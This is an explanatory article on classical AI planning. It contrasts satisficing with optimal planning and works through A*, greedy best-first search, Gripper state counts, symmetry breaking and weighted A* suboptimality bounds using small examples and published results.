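# Satisficing and Optimal Planning in Classical AI Planning and Heuristic Search

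## What a planner is asked to find

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *What is Planning?* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives as examples a satellite that photographs patches of the Earth, an automated greenhouse, simulated attacks on computer networks and the card game FreeCell. A single planner should handle all of these, as well as problems its programmers never saw, so it has to work from the description alone. This aim dates back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell wrote in 1959.

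Classical planning is the simplest version of the problem. There is one agent, every action has a predictable outcome, the planner has a complete description of the situation, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. A planning course at the University of Basel defines two separate computational problems in this setting. Satisficing planning returns any plan that solves the task, while optimal planning returns one of minimal cost. In both cases, the right answer for a task without a plan is "unsolvable". Many requests fall between these two, and much of the field's work over the decades has gone into them.

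### Tasks, plans and costs

Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to get to a house. The van can drive straight to the house at a cost of 6, or to a bridge at a cost of 2 and then on to the house at a cost of 3. Loading and unloading cost 1 each.

Richter and Westphal (2010), in *The LAMA Planner*, give a formal definition of a planning task that fits this case well. It has five parts:

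- a set of variables, each with finitely many values (the van is at the depot, the bridge or the house; the parcel is at one of those places or in the van);
- an initial state, which gives every variable a value;
- a goal, which fixes the values of some variables and may leave others open (the parcel must be at the house, the van can be anywhere);
- a set of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it (loading at the depot requires van and parcel to be there, and puts the parcel in the van);
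- a cost for each action, which is a whole number and never negative.

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state that meets the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is applied. The plan's cost is the sum of its action costs. "Load, drive to the house, unload" is a plan of cost 8. "Load, drive to the bridge, drive to the house, unload" has one more action but a cost of 7. There are infinitely many other plans, since the van can drive in circles any number of times first.

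The cost of a cheapest plan for a task is written C\*. Here C\* = 7. Any plan must load and unload the parcel, which costs 2, and get the van from the depot to the house, which costs at least 5, so no plan can cost less than 7. Proving this is a separate problem from finding the plan of cost 7, even when the proof is short.

The delivery task has 3 × 4 = 12 states, but the same kind of task with ten places and ten parcels has 10 × 11<sup>10</sup>, or about 260 billion. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the description, and Helmert and Röger note that some standard benchmarks have more than 10<sup>200</sup> reachable states. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Helmert and Röger still call it the easy case compared with planning that involves chance or hidden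 information.

### Searching the state space

Most of the planners discussed here treat a task as a map. Each state is a point, each action that applies in a state is a one-way road to another state, and a plan is a route from the initial state to any state that meets the goal. The planner starts with the initial state and generates neighbours as it needs them, rather than building the whole map. To *expand* a state is to generate every state that one action can reach from it. The planner keeps the states it has generated but not yet expanded in the *open list*, and search algorithms differ mainly in which state they take off that list next.

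The search usually chooses which state to expand next using two numbers, g and h. The cost of the cheapest path found so far from the initial state to a given state is g. The estimated remaining cost from that state to a goal is h, and the rule that produces this estimate is called a *heuristic*. The planner does not have the true cheapest remaining cost, h\*. If it did, it would need to do little searching.

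Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A\* (pronounced "A star"), the algorithm from which much of this field descends. It adds the two numbers, f = g + h, to estimate the cost of the cheapest route through a state, and then repeats a simple loop:

1. Take the state with the lowest f off the open list, preferring a goal state if there is a tie.
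2. If it is a goal state, stop and return the path to it.
3. Otherwise expand it, compute f for each neighbour, and put new neighbours on the open list. If the search has just found a cheaper path to a state it had already seen, record the cheaper path and put the state back if necessary.

A\* stops when a goal state has the lowest f on the open list, not when a goal state first appears among the neighbours.

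Whether A\* returns a lowest-cost path depends on h. A heuristic is *admissible* if h never exceeds h\*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give the example of straight-line distance between cities, which is admissible because no road can be shorter than the straight line. They prove that A\* with an admissible heuristic returns a lowest-cost path, and the core of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose A\* were about to stop at a goal with a path that costs more than C\*. Some state n on a lowest-cost path is still on the open list, with its g already correct. Because h(n) is no more than h\*(n), f(n) is no more than g(n) + h\*(n), which is C\*. So n has a lower f than the goal, and A\* would have taken n instead.

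Ruml points out in *Planning Algorithms*, a talk on search, that the same reasoning gives a lower bound on C\*, the minimum cost of any plan, even before the search finishes. With an admissible h, this bound is the lowest f on the open list at any point during the search.

*Consistency* is a stronger property than admissibility. It requires that for any two states m and n, h(m) is at most the cost of getting from m to n plus h(n), much as one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two together. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give an example of a violation: a start state has an estimate of 8, and a neighbour 6 away has an estimate of 1. If reaching the goal from the start costs at least 8, then at least 2 must remain after spending 6, so the neighbour's estimate leaves out information contained in the start state's estimate. With a consistent heuristic, A\* has found the cheapest path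 to any state by the time it expands that state, so it never needs to expand it again. Consistency also implies admissibility if h is 0 at the goal, because the intermediate estimates cancel when the inequality is summed along a cheapest path to the goal.

Their paper also proves that, when the heuristic is consistent, any other algorithm that guarantees a cheapest path and has no better information about the remaining costs must expand every state that A\* expands, ties aside. A user who needs that guarantee and has only this heuristic therefore cannot reduce the number of expansions by switching algorithms.

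Its closing pages already address users who "would be satisfied" with a path that may not be minimal. For them, A\* can run with a larger h that sometimes overestimates. In the road example, where x and y are the east–west and north–south distances to the goal, x + y can replace the straight-line distance. Real roads usually wind enough that A\* still finds a shortest path, often after fewer expansions, but it is no longer guaranteed to do so.

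*Greedy best-first search* goes further and ignores g. It always expands the open state with the lowest h, the one that looks nearest to the goal. The method comes from the Graph Traverser, a program that Doran and Michie tested on sliding-tile puzzles in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* (1966). They called a short solution "elegant" and a short search "economical", and built the program to be economical, accepting any path to the goal. They also had figures for groups of people new to the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame. These groups had path efficiencies of 30 to 40 per cent, where 100 per cent means that the solution is as short as possible.

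### Two searches on four states

A graph with only four states is enough to make A\* and greedy search disagree. Let S be the start and G the goal, with one route through A and another through B. The steps from S to A and from A to G cost 3 each. The steps from S to B and from B to G cost 4 each. So the route through A costs 6, the route through B costs 8, and C\* = 6. The heuristic gives these estimates:

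| State | Estimate h | True cost to go h\* |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 0 |

No estimate exceeds the true cost, so h is admissible, and a check of the four steps shows that it is consistent too. It is just much too hopeful about B. A\* runs as follows:

| State taken off the open list | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|
| S (f = 0 + 5 = 5) | B (f = 4 + 1 = 5), A (f = 3 + 3 = 6) |
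| B (f = 5) | A (f = 6), G (f = 8 + 0 = 8) |
| A (f = 6) | G (f = 6 + 0 = 6) |
| G (f = 6) | the search stops and returns S–A–G, cost 6 |

The error at B sends A\* the wrong way at first, and after two expansions it has a complete path to the goal with a cost of 8. It continues because A is still on the list with f = 6 and might lead to a lower-cost path. Expanding A lowers the cost of reaching G from 8 to 6, and now nothing on the list can lead to a lower-cost path.

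Greedy search also begins at S, then compares h(A) = 3 with h(B) = 1 and expands B. It finds G with h = 0, takes G off the list and returns S–B–G, at a cost of 8. It has expanded only S and B, never A, while A\* expanded three states. Its plan costs a third more than necessary.

The saving here is only one expansion, but it can grow with the problem. Thayer and Ruml's *A Survey of Suboptimal Search Algorithms* compares the two algorithms on grids with 35 per cent of the cells blocked. As the grids got wider, greedy search generated far fewer states than A\*, but its paths cost more. The survey also explains why A\* returns to earlier states. As a search moves towards the goal, real costs replace the underestimates in h and f rises, so states left behind near the start look attractive again. The return from B to A is a small example of this.

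### What a user can ask for

A\* can need time and memory that grow exponentially with the problem, and Ruml draws the blunt conclusion: "We must trade cost for time." There are several ways to write the terms of that trade, and each makes a different set of answers correct. On the four-state graph they come out like this:

| Request | Condition on the answer | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan | it reaches the goal | cost 6 or cost 8 |
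| A cheapest plan | cost equal to C\*, with proof | cost 6 |
| A plan within a factor w of the cheapest | cost at most w × C\* | for w = 1.2, only cost 6; for w = 1.5, either |
| A plan within a budget C | cost at most C | for C = 7, only cost 6; for C = 8, either; for C = 5, none exists |
| The best plan by a deadline | the cheapest found in time | perhaps cost 8 after two expansions and cost 6 after three |
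| Several good plans | for instance, all plans up to some cost | both, if the limit is 8 |

Bounded-suboptimal search is the task of finding a plan that costs at most w times C\*, the cost of the lowest-cost plan. A planner can confirm that a plan meets this limit without computing C\*, by using the lower bound on C\*. After two expansions, A\* has a path of cost 8, and the lowest f on its open list is 6. C\* is therefore at least 6, and the path costs at most 8/6, or about 1.33, times C\*. If the user had asked for w = 1.5, the search could stop there. The standard algorithm for bounded-suboptimal search is weighted A\*, which multiplies h by w before adding it to g.

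A budget, by contrast, is an absolute limit that does not depend on C\*. A driver with fuel for 8 units of road needs a route no longer than that, and knowing that a route is within 33 per cent of the shortest does not show whether the fuel will last. If the budget is too small for any plan, the planner must prove that none fits, which amounts to proving a lower bound on C\*.

Ruml distinguishes two kinds of deadline. In what Ruml calls a contract setting, the planner has a fixed time limit, known in advance, and can pace its search to fit. An anytime algorithm may be interrupted at any moment, so it finds some plan early and then looks for better ones. Ruml also lists users who would rather combine plan cost and search time into a single score, such as the total time until the goal is reached, including search. For these users, a lowest-cost plan is the wrong choice if finding it takes ten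 extra minutes of search and saves only one minute of driving.

Users usually ask for several plans because the cost function leaves out some of their preferences. Someone who will be affected by the plan may want to see the alternatives.

### Where "satisficing" comes from

The term "satisficing" predates AI planners and originally meant something different. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sought to replace the "economic man" of textbooks, who compares every alternative and picks the best, with a chooser who has limited information and computing power. In one example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. An obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon's first reply is that the seller may never have both offers at once, because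 each must be accepted or refused before the next one arrives.

Psychologists call such a threshold an *aspiration level*. With experience, it rises when satisfactory offers prove easy to find and falls when they prove scarce. Simon shows in an appendix that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers could calculate the optimal threshold for each day. Most sellers lack this information, so they start high and adjust. The 1955 paper refers to "satisfactory" alternatives, and the verb "satisfice" appeared in its 1956 companion. Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture gives the mature definition, in which a chooser searches for alternatives and takes the first one that meets the aspiration level.

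In 1975 Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane applied satisficing to the theory of problem-solving programs. They imagined someone who digs for buried treasure chests and stops at the first one, with every chest counted as equally good. The mathematical problem is to choose where to dig first so as to keep the expected effort low. In the simplest case, the digger should start at the site with the highest chance of treasure per unit of digging. This version of satisficing still stops at the first solution that meets the level of aspiration, but that level is now so low that any solution meets it.

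Planning researchers adopted the word in roughly this thinner sense. In *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2011) report on the 2004 planning competition, the first to put optimal and satisficing planners in separate tracks. They define an optimal planner as one that proves a guarantee on the quality of its solution, and a satisficing planner as one that proves only that its solution is correct. They had used the label "sub-optimal" during the competition but dropped it as misleading, because a planner without a guarantee may still return a lowest-cost plan. For example, if h(B) is raised from 1 to 4 in the four-state graph, greedy search goes through A and returns the plan of cost 6. This is still satisficing planning, because the search has not proved that 6 is the minimum. In current usage, the term also implies that any plan is acceptable but lower-cost plans are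 preferred (Linköping University course, 2022).

So a satisficing planner usually has no aspiration level beyond reaching the goal. Among the requests in the table, the plan within a budget is closest to what Simon's house seller wants, and Simon came close to describing it. In his 1955 paper, he observed that in linear programming, a method for planning production under limits on labour or steel, one can replace "maximize the pay-off" with "the pay-off must exceed this amount". The requirement becomes one more constraint, and once a program meets it, there is no need to ask whether a better one exists. The two meanings of satisficing differ most clearly after the first success. The seller accepts a good enough offer and sells the house, whereas the LAMA planner described by Richter and Westphal, which won the satisficing track of the 2008 competition, keeps looking for lower-cost plans until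 it exhausts the search space or someone stops it.

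## Moving balls between two rooms: why proof costs more than discovery

Researchers compare planners on benchmark domains, which are families of related tasks that differ mainly in size. One of the simplest is Gripper, from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A robot with two hands stands in a room with some balls, and the goal is to move all the balls to the room next door. The robot can pick up a ball with a free hand, put a ball down, or move to the other room. Every action has a cost of 1, so a plan with the lowest total cost is also the shortest.

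With four balls, a plan is obvious. The robot picks up two balls, moves to the other room and puts them down, which takes 5 actions. It goes back, which takes 1, and repeats the first 5 with the other two balls, for a total of 11. It is easy to see that no plan is shorter. The robot must pick up and put down every ball, which takes 8 actions, and because it can carry only two at a time, it must cross twice and return once. For any even number n of balls, the same reasoning gives 2n + (n − 1) = 3n − 1 actions, or 47 for 16 balls. *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) uses this rule to prove that a program written for Gripper can produce shortest plans in polynomial time.

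General planners had much more trouble. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, reported that two of the best optimal planners of the time could solve at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable limits on time and memory. FF, a satisficing planner from 2001, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Breadth-first search, which has no heuristic and works outwards from the initial state, also solved those 8 tasks quickly, so the optimal planners' sophisticated heuristics seemed to help very little. Helmert and Röger proved that even much better heuristics would hardly have helped.

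### How many states A\* has to expand

The first step is to count the states. Take four balls, and suppose the robot is in one particular room:

- If its hands are empty, each ball can be in either room, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 states.
- If it holds one ball, there are 4 choices of ball, 2 choices of hand and 2<sup>3</sup> arrangements of the other balls, which gives 64.
- If it holds two, there are 4 × 3 ways to fill the left and right hands and 2<sup>2</sup> arrangements of the rest, which gives 48.

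The total is 128, and the robot can be in either room, so there are 256 states. For n balls, the same count gives 2(2<sup>n</sup> + 2n·2<sup>n−1</sup> + n(n − 1)·2<sup>n−2</sup>) states.

Suppose A\* uses an almost perfect heuristic, one that underestimates the true remaining cost h\* by only a small constant c (and is never below 0). With c = 1, any state on a cheapest plan has g + h\* = 11 and therefore f = 10. A\* has to expand every such state before it can stop, because the heuristic does not rule out a 10-action plan through it. States that are not on any cheapest plan have an f of at least 11, so A\* need not expand them.

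The heuristic would still save a lot of work if few states were on optimal plans, but in Gripper about half are. When n is even, an optimal plan always carries two balls across and comes back with none, so each room always has an even number of balls, counting carried balls as in the robot's room. Conversely, the robot can take the balls in any order, so almost every state with even numbers is on some optimal plan. With four balls and the robot in a particular room, there are 21 states with all four balls in that room, 42 with two there and 1 with none. That makes 64 states, or 128 for both rooms. Two of these are not on any optimal plan, because in one the robot has crossed without taking any balls and in the other it has gone back after delivering them all. A\* also does not need to expand the goal state, which leaves 125.

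Helmert and Röger prove that the number is exactly half the states minus 3 for every even n from 4 upwards, and that an error of 2 gives the same number. With an error of 3 or more, A\* also has to expand nearly all the states with odd numbers of balls in the rooms:

| Balls | Actions in a cheapest plan | Reachable states | Expansions, error 1 or 2 | Expansions, error 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
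| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

Going from 4 balls to 16 makes the plan about four times as long but multiplies the number of expansions by about 40,000. For the largest standard task, which has 42 balls, the formula gives about 2 quadrillion expansions with an error of 1. Once the error reaches 3, A\* skips only states that take at least as many actions to reach as the whole plan, so it has no advantage over breadth-first search.

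Later measurements with a real heuristic fit this well. Pochter, Zohar and Rosenschein (2011), in *Exploiting Problem Symmetries in State-Based Planners*, ran A\* on the 16-ball task with LM-cut, one of the best admissible heuristics then available, and again with no heuristic. Both runs expanded about 10.1 million states, practically all of the states in the task. The run with LM-cut took 1,320 seconds and the other took 90, because computing LM-cut for each state takes time.

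In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that A\* needs only a linear number of expansions if the heuristic's error is constant, there is one goal state, and only one path leads to each state. The theorem doesn't contradict Pohl's result, because many paths lead to the same state in Gripper, where 16 balls can be fetched in 16!, or about 21 trillion, different orders.

Helmert and Röger found similar growth in other domains. In one, a lift has to bring n passengers, each waiting on a different floor, down to the ground floor. With an error of 4, A\* must expand all but about (2/3)<sup>n</sup> of the states, so with ten passengers it can skip less than 2 per cent. In another, a robot arm has to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With 15 blocks and an error of 1, A\* needs over 103 million expansions. They chose these families of tasks for their proofs. On competition tasks, they also measured exponential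 growth for Gripper and the lifts, but call the results for parcel delivery and block stacking less conclusive.

### Discovery and proof

*Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati, 2011) is mainly about how very low-cost actions mislead a search, but it also divides the work of a search into discovery, which is finding the plan, and proof, which is verifying that no other plan costs less. A\* mixes the two and returns nothing until both are finished.

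The four-ball task with an error of 1 shows how much more work proof can take than discovery. Suppose A\* breaks ties between equal f values in favour of the lowest h. Every state before the goal on an optimal plan has f = 10, so A\* follows one such plan directly and generates the goal after 11 expansions. But the goal has f = 11, and A\* must expand the 114 other states with f = 10 before it can return the plan it has found. With 16 balls, discovery takes 47 expansions and the proof takes another 5,046,222. Helmert and Röger likewise conclude that the main difficulty in optimal planning generally is proving that no shorter plan exists.

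A user who gives up the proof here risks little if the planner is at all sensible. A robot that carries the 16 balls one at a time needs 63 actions instead of 47, about a third more.

Cushing and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose a task has a plan with 10 actions and another with 1,000, and either could have the lower cost. Finding the short plan takes time exponential in 10 at most. Proving that it has the lower cost takes time exponential in at least 1,000, because a planner with no special knowledge of the domain must search far enough to find the long plan. This result rests on standard assumptions in complexity theory, and it depends heavily on the planner's lack of special knowledge. A person can prove in a couple of sentences that Gripper requires 11 actions, by counting balls and hands, whereas A\* must go through all the states that might have led to a lower-cost plan.

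A different search with the same consistent heuristic cannot shorten this proof, but it can change the order of the expansions. Cushing and colleagues point out that A\*'s order is the worst possible for a user who may stop the search early, because it expands the optimal solution last. Such a user gets a better lower bound but no plan. A search can instead look for plans first, then complete the proof if time remains. This takes some extra work in total, because the search also expands states that the proof did not need.

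### Treating the balls as interchangeable

The theorem covers A\* and other algorithms that rely only on expanding individual states and an admissible heuristic. Helmert and Röger note that it does not cover planners that recognise symmetric states, and they suggest recognising such symmetries as a way forward.

A planner could search far fewer states in Gripper by ignoring which ball is which and which hand holds it. A state would then consist of three facts: which room the robot is in, how many balls it is holding, and how many are on the floor of the first room. With n balls there are 6n such states, which is 24 for four balls and 96 for 16 balls, compared with 10 million for 16 balls otherwise.

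The hard part is getting a general planner to notice this without being told about balls. Pochter and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. Before the search, convert the task description into a graph of its variables, values and actions. Standard software then looks for ways to swap parts of the graph that leave its structure unchanged, such as exchanging two balls.
2. Keep only swaps that also leave the initial state and the goal unchanged.
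3. During the search, use these swaps to convert each new state into a standard representative. If the search has already met that representative, treat the new state as the old one.

A\* keeps its guarantee, because a swap turns any plan from one state into an equally long plan from the other. On the 16-ball task with LM-cut, expansions fell from 10.1 million to 561, and the time fell from 22 minutes to 0.14 seconds. There were more than 96 expansions because the planner's quick, greedy method of choosing representatives sometimes gives two equivalent states different ones. A\* solved 7 of the 20 Gripper tasks without the technique and all 20 with it, including the 42-ball task in about 10 seconds.

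Few domains are as symmetric as Gripper. Domshlak, Katz and Shleyfman (2012), in *Enhanced Symmetry Breaking in Cost-Optimal Planning as Forward Search*, extended the method so that swaps no longer have to preserve the initial state, and tested it on tasks from the first six planning competitions. With LM-cut, A\* solved 598 tasks without symmetry breaking, 627 with the earlier method and 635 with theirs. Thirteen of the 37 tasks gained over the search without symmetry breaking were from Gripper. Across all the other domains, the number solved rose from 591 to 615, about 4 per cent.

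Symbolic search instead works with whole sets of states at once. It stores a set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one yes/no variable after another to decide whether a state belongs to the set, and computes the successors of the entire set together. The planner still covers every state that the proof requires, but no longer one by one. "An even number of balls in each room" briefly describes millions of states, and a diagram for it only has to track whether the number so far is odd or even. Not every domain has sets that are this easy to represent. *Limits and Possibilities of BDDs in State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2008) derives both polynomial upper bounds and exponential lower bounds on the size of these diagrams for typical benchmark problems.

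### Equally hard in general, unequal in practice

Gripper is unusual in that optimal plans are easy to compute once one knows the rule. For planning in general, *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that deciding whether a task has any plan and deciding whether it has a plan of at most k actions are both PSPACE-complete. By this measure, finding a short plan is no harder than finding any plan.

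Bylander uses a halving procedure to show that polynomial memory is enough. A program checks whether one state can be reached from another in at most N actions by trying every state as the halfway point and running the same check on each half. It stores only one halfway point per level of recursion, and there are about log N levels. With n yes/no facts there are at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, so a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> actions, and about n levels suffice. The program may still need exponential time, and the plan may be exponentially long.

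Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating the computation of a machine with polynomial memory into a planning task. Each step the machine can take becomes an action, and the task has a plan exactly when the machine reaches an accepting state. Limiting plans to k actions does not change the complexity class. The halving procedure can handle the limit, and a program that solves the limited problem can also solve the unlimited one if k is high enough that every solvable task has a plan within the limit. Finding a lowest-cost plan when actions have different costs is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*.

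In particular benchmark domains, finding any plan is often easier than finding an optimal one. Helmert's thesis, which includes results first published in 2003, analyses 180 variants of transport and route planning. If fuel is unlimited, a program can find a plan or determine that none exists in polynomial time. Deciding whether there is a plan within a given cost is NP-complete in all 180 variants, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find optimal plans unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

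One truck is enough to make optimization hard. Suppose that it can carry any number of parcels, drive directly between any two places, and starts at an empty depot. It has to load and unload each parcel and visit each place where a parcel starts or ends. Helmert shows that the cost of a cheapest plan is

2 × (number of parcels) + (number of places) + (number of second visits).

If one parcel has to go from A to B and another from B to A, the truck must visit one of the two places twice, and the cost is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. With many parcels, the deliveries form many overlapping loops. To find an optimal plan, the planner has to choose the smallest set of places to visit twice that breaks every loop, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. If any plan will do, the truck can deliver one parcel at a time.

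The general result and the domain results are compatible because they cover different sets of tasks. Bylander's set includes tasks that encode arbitrary computations. For those, finding any plan is already as hard as the complexity class allows, so optimal planning cannot be harder. The delivery domains contain no such tasks. A truck can always drive back, and a delivered parcel does not get in the way of the next one, so a planner can achieve the goals one by one. This makes it easy to find a plan, but finding an optimal plan still requires finding the best order.

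A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. For a machine-shop domain called Schedule, Helmert gives an optimal algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but the exponent is 614,400 for the competition tasks.

Finding any plan at all is also hard in some benchmarks. Helmert (2006) proves in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in Airport, a domain where aircraft must move on the ground without blocking each other, and that some Airport tasks have only exponentially long plans. In the transport domains, limiting fuel is enough to make deciding whether a plan exists NP-complete. Helmert explains that limited fuel restricts how many trips a plan can contain, so a planner looking for any plan is already looking for a short one.

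## Weighted A\*: a plan within a chosen factor of the cheapest

In 1970 Ira Pohl proposed multiplying the heuristic in A\* by a constant w of at least 1, so that the search goes back less often to states near the start:

f = g + w·h

The rest of the A\* loop stays the same. If the heuristic is reasonably accurate, a step towards the goal now reduces w·h by more than it increases g, so f tends to fall along a promising path. With w = 1 the algorithm is A\*, and as w grows, it expands nodes in an order closer to that of greedy search. If h is admissible, the plan it returns costs at most w × C\*.

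On the four-state graph, the route through A costs 6 and the route through B costs 8. Weighted A\* runs as follows, with f in brackets:

| Step | w = 2 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expand S; open list: B (6), A (9) | expand S; open list: B (5.2), A (6.6) |
| 2 | expand B; open list: G (8), A (9) | expand B; open list: A (6.6), G (8) |
| 3 | take G; return S–B–G, cost 8 | expand A; open list: G (6) |
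| 4 | | take G; return S–A–G, cost 6 |

With w = 2, the search expands the same two states as greedy search and returns a plan that costs 1.33 times C\*. With w = 1.2, a plan of cost 8 would exceed the limit of 7.2. The search finds that plan at step 2 but doesn't return it, because A has a lower f than G. It returns the plan of cost 6 instead. The outcome changes at w = 5/3, where A's f of 3 + 3w reaches G's f of 8. With w = 1.5, the search therefore still returns the plan of cost 6, although the limit of 9 would allow the plan of cost 8.

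### Proving the limit

The proof starts from the same fact as the one for A\*. Until the search ends, some state n on a cheapest path is on the open list with a correct g, meaning that g(n) equals g\*(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n. At first this is the start state. Each time the search expands such a state, the next one along the path takes over its role. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, set out the rest as a chain of inequalities:

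1. The search always takes the state with the lowest f, so that f is at most f(n) = g\*(n) + w·h(n).
2. Because h is admissible, h(n) is at most h\*(n), so f(n) is at most g\*(n) + w·h\*(n).
3. Because w is at least 1, this is at most w·g\*(n) + w·h\*(n).
4. Because n is on a cheapest path, g\*(n) + h\*(n) = C\*, so the total in step 3 is w·C\*.

When the search takes the goal off the list, h is 0, so f equals the cost of the plan. The plan therefore costs at most w·C\*.

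Step 2 relies on admissibility, and admissibility also forces h to be 0 at the goal. If h could be as much as twice h\*, the same steps would only give a limit of 2w·C\*.

### Finding a cheaper path to a state already expanded

The proof assumes that the search puts a state back on the open list whenever it finds a cheaper path to it. A\* never has to do this if its heuristic is consistent, but weighted A\* may have to, because w·h can be inconsistent even when h is consistent.

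Suppose a state Q can be reached from the start directly at cost 4, or through P at cost 3 (1 to reach P, then 2 to reach Q). The goal is 6 beyond Q, so C\* = 9. The heuristic is 3 at P and 1 at Q. This is consistent because it falls by 2 from P to Q, no more than the cost of that step. With w = 2, the weighted estimate falls by 4 over that step. Q gets f = 4 + 2 = 6 and P gets f = 1 + 6 = 7, so the search expands Q first, using the direct path of cost 4. It finds the path of cost 3 to Q later, when it expands P. It can then expand Q again and return the plan of cost 9, or leave Q alone and return the plan of cost 10.

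If h is consistent, a weighted A\* that never re-expands a state still returns a plan within w·C\*. The earlier proof has to change because the open state on the cheapest path may no longer have a correct g. The new proof shows that the search reaches every state it expands at no more than w times the cheapest cost. Suppose u is the first expanded state to break this bound, so g(u) > w·g\*(u). When the search expands u, some state v on the cheapest path to u is still open. Its predecessor on that path met the bound, so g(v) is at most w·g\*(v). By consistency, h(v) is at most the cost from v to u plus h(u). Therefore f(v) is at most w·g\*(u) + w·h(u), which is less than g(u) + w·h(u) = f(u). The search would have expanded v before u, which is a contradiction. The bound also applies to the goal, so the plan costs at most w·C\*.

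Skipping re-expansions may not save time. Their number is exponential in the worst case, but a search that skips them can return a costlier plan. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains that weighted A\* must expand every state whose f is below that of the plan it returns, so a costlier plan can mean more distinct states to expand.

With an inconsistent heuristic, a search that skips re-expansions can return a plan that costs more than the limit. In a second example, the direct road to Q costs 22, the way through P costs 1 + 1, and the goal is 10 beyond Q. The heuristic h is 11 at P, which is the exact remaining cost, and 0 at Q. Both estimates are admissible, but h falls by 11 over a step that costs 1. With w = 2, Q has f = 22 and P has f = 23, so the search again expands Q first. If it does not re-expand Q after expanding P, it returns a plan of cost 32, which is over the limit of 24,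 twice the C\* of 12.

Chen and Sturtevant (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Avoiding Reopenings in Best First Suboptimal Search*, prove that if the search never re-expands states, no ranking based only on g and h can keep plan cost within the limit on every task with an inconsistent heuristic. The proof makes a few mild assumptions, such as preferring the lower g when two states have equal h. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, bound the resulting loss in plan quality by the amount of inconsistency along cheapest paths.

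*Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) shows that weighted search without re-expansions may find no plan at all for a robot among moving obstacles. Each state in this problem is a place together with a period during which it is safe, and a robot that arrives late in the period may miss its chance to move on. An earlier remedy was to keep two copies of each state. Allowing re-expansions also restores the guarantee, and in one worked example it took 6 expansions instead of 9.

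### Choosing where to allow the extra cost

Dividing f by w does not change the order in which the search expands states, so weighted A\* can equally well rank them by h + g/w. With this ranking, g may be up to w times too high at any point along a path. Other rankings distribute this allowance for excess cost unevenly.

Chen and Sturtevant introduced two such rankings in *Conditions for Avoiding Node Re-expansions in Bounded Suboptimal Search* (2019) and worked out the general conditions in 2021. Their central requirement is that whenever the search expands a state n, its rank must be no higher than g\*(n) + h(n), which is a lower bound on the cost of any plan through n. For the goal, whose rank is C/w for a plan of cost C, this gives C/w ≤ C\*. If h never changes by more than the cost of a step in either direction, a ranking meets the requirement without re-expansions as long as it doesn't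 rise too steeply: when g and h both grow by some amount, the rank may grow by at most twice that amount. One ranking that uses this freedom fully, called PWXD, has two parts:

- g + h, while g is less than h;
- (g + (2w − 1)·h)/w, from then on.

The search behaves like A\* in the early part of a path and like weighted A\* with a weight of 2w − 1 in the later part. For w = 1.5 the later weight is 2. The early part of the path uses up little of the allowance, which leaves more for the rest. Chen and Sturtevant compared average expansions on 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version of the eight-puzzle, and on 50 instances of a pancake puzzle, in which a player sorts a stack of 12 pancakes by flipping the top part of it and larger pancakes cost more to flip:

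| Puzzle and ranking | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle, weighted A\* | 273,101 | 40,544 | 11,600 | 3,758 |
| 15-puzzle, PWXD | 70,799 | 11,230 | 4,978 | 4,621 |
| Pancakes, weighted A\* | 8,498,635 | 973,556 | 22,732 | 33 |
| Pancakes, PWXD | 988,899 | 23,718 | 367 | 29 |

PWXD finds worse plans than weighted A\*, averaging 66.8 moves against 56.4 on the 15-puzzle with w = 1.5. Chen and Sturtevant reply that the task is to find a plan within the limit, not to minimize its cost. The gains were smaller on 160 tasks from the 2018 planning competition. At w = 2, PWXD solved 74 tasks and weighted A\* solved 69, but at w = 10, PWXD solved 74 and weighted A\* solved 77. The opposite approach, which allows most of the extra cost near the start, did very badly on the puzzles, needing 2.8 million expansions on the 15-puzzle at w = 2.

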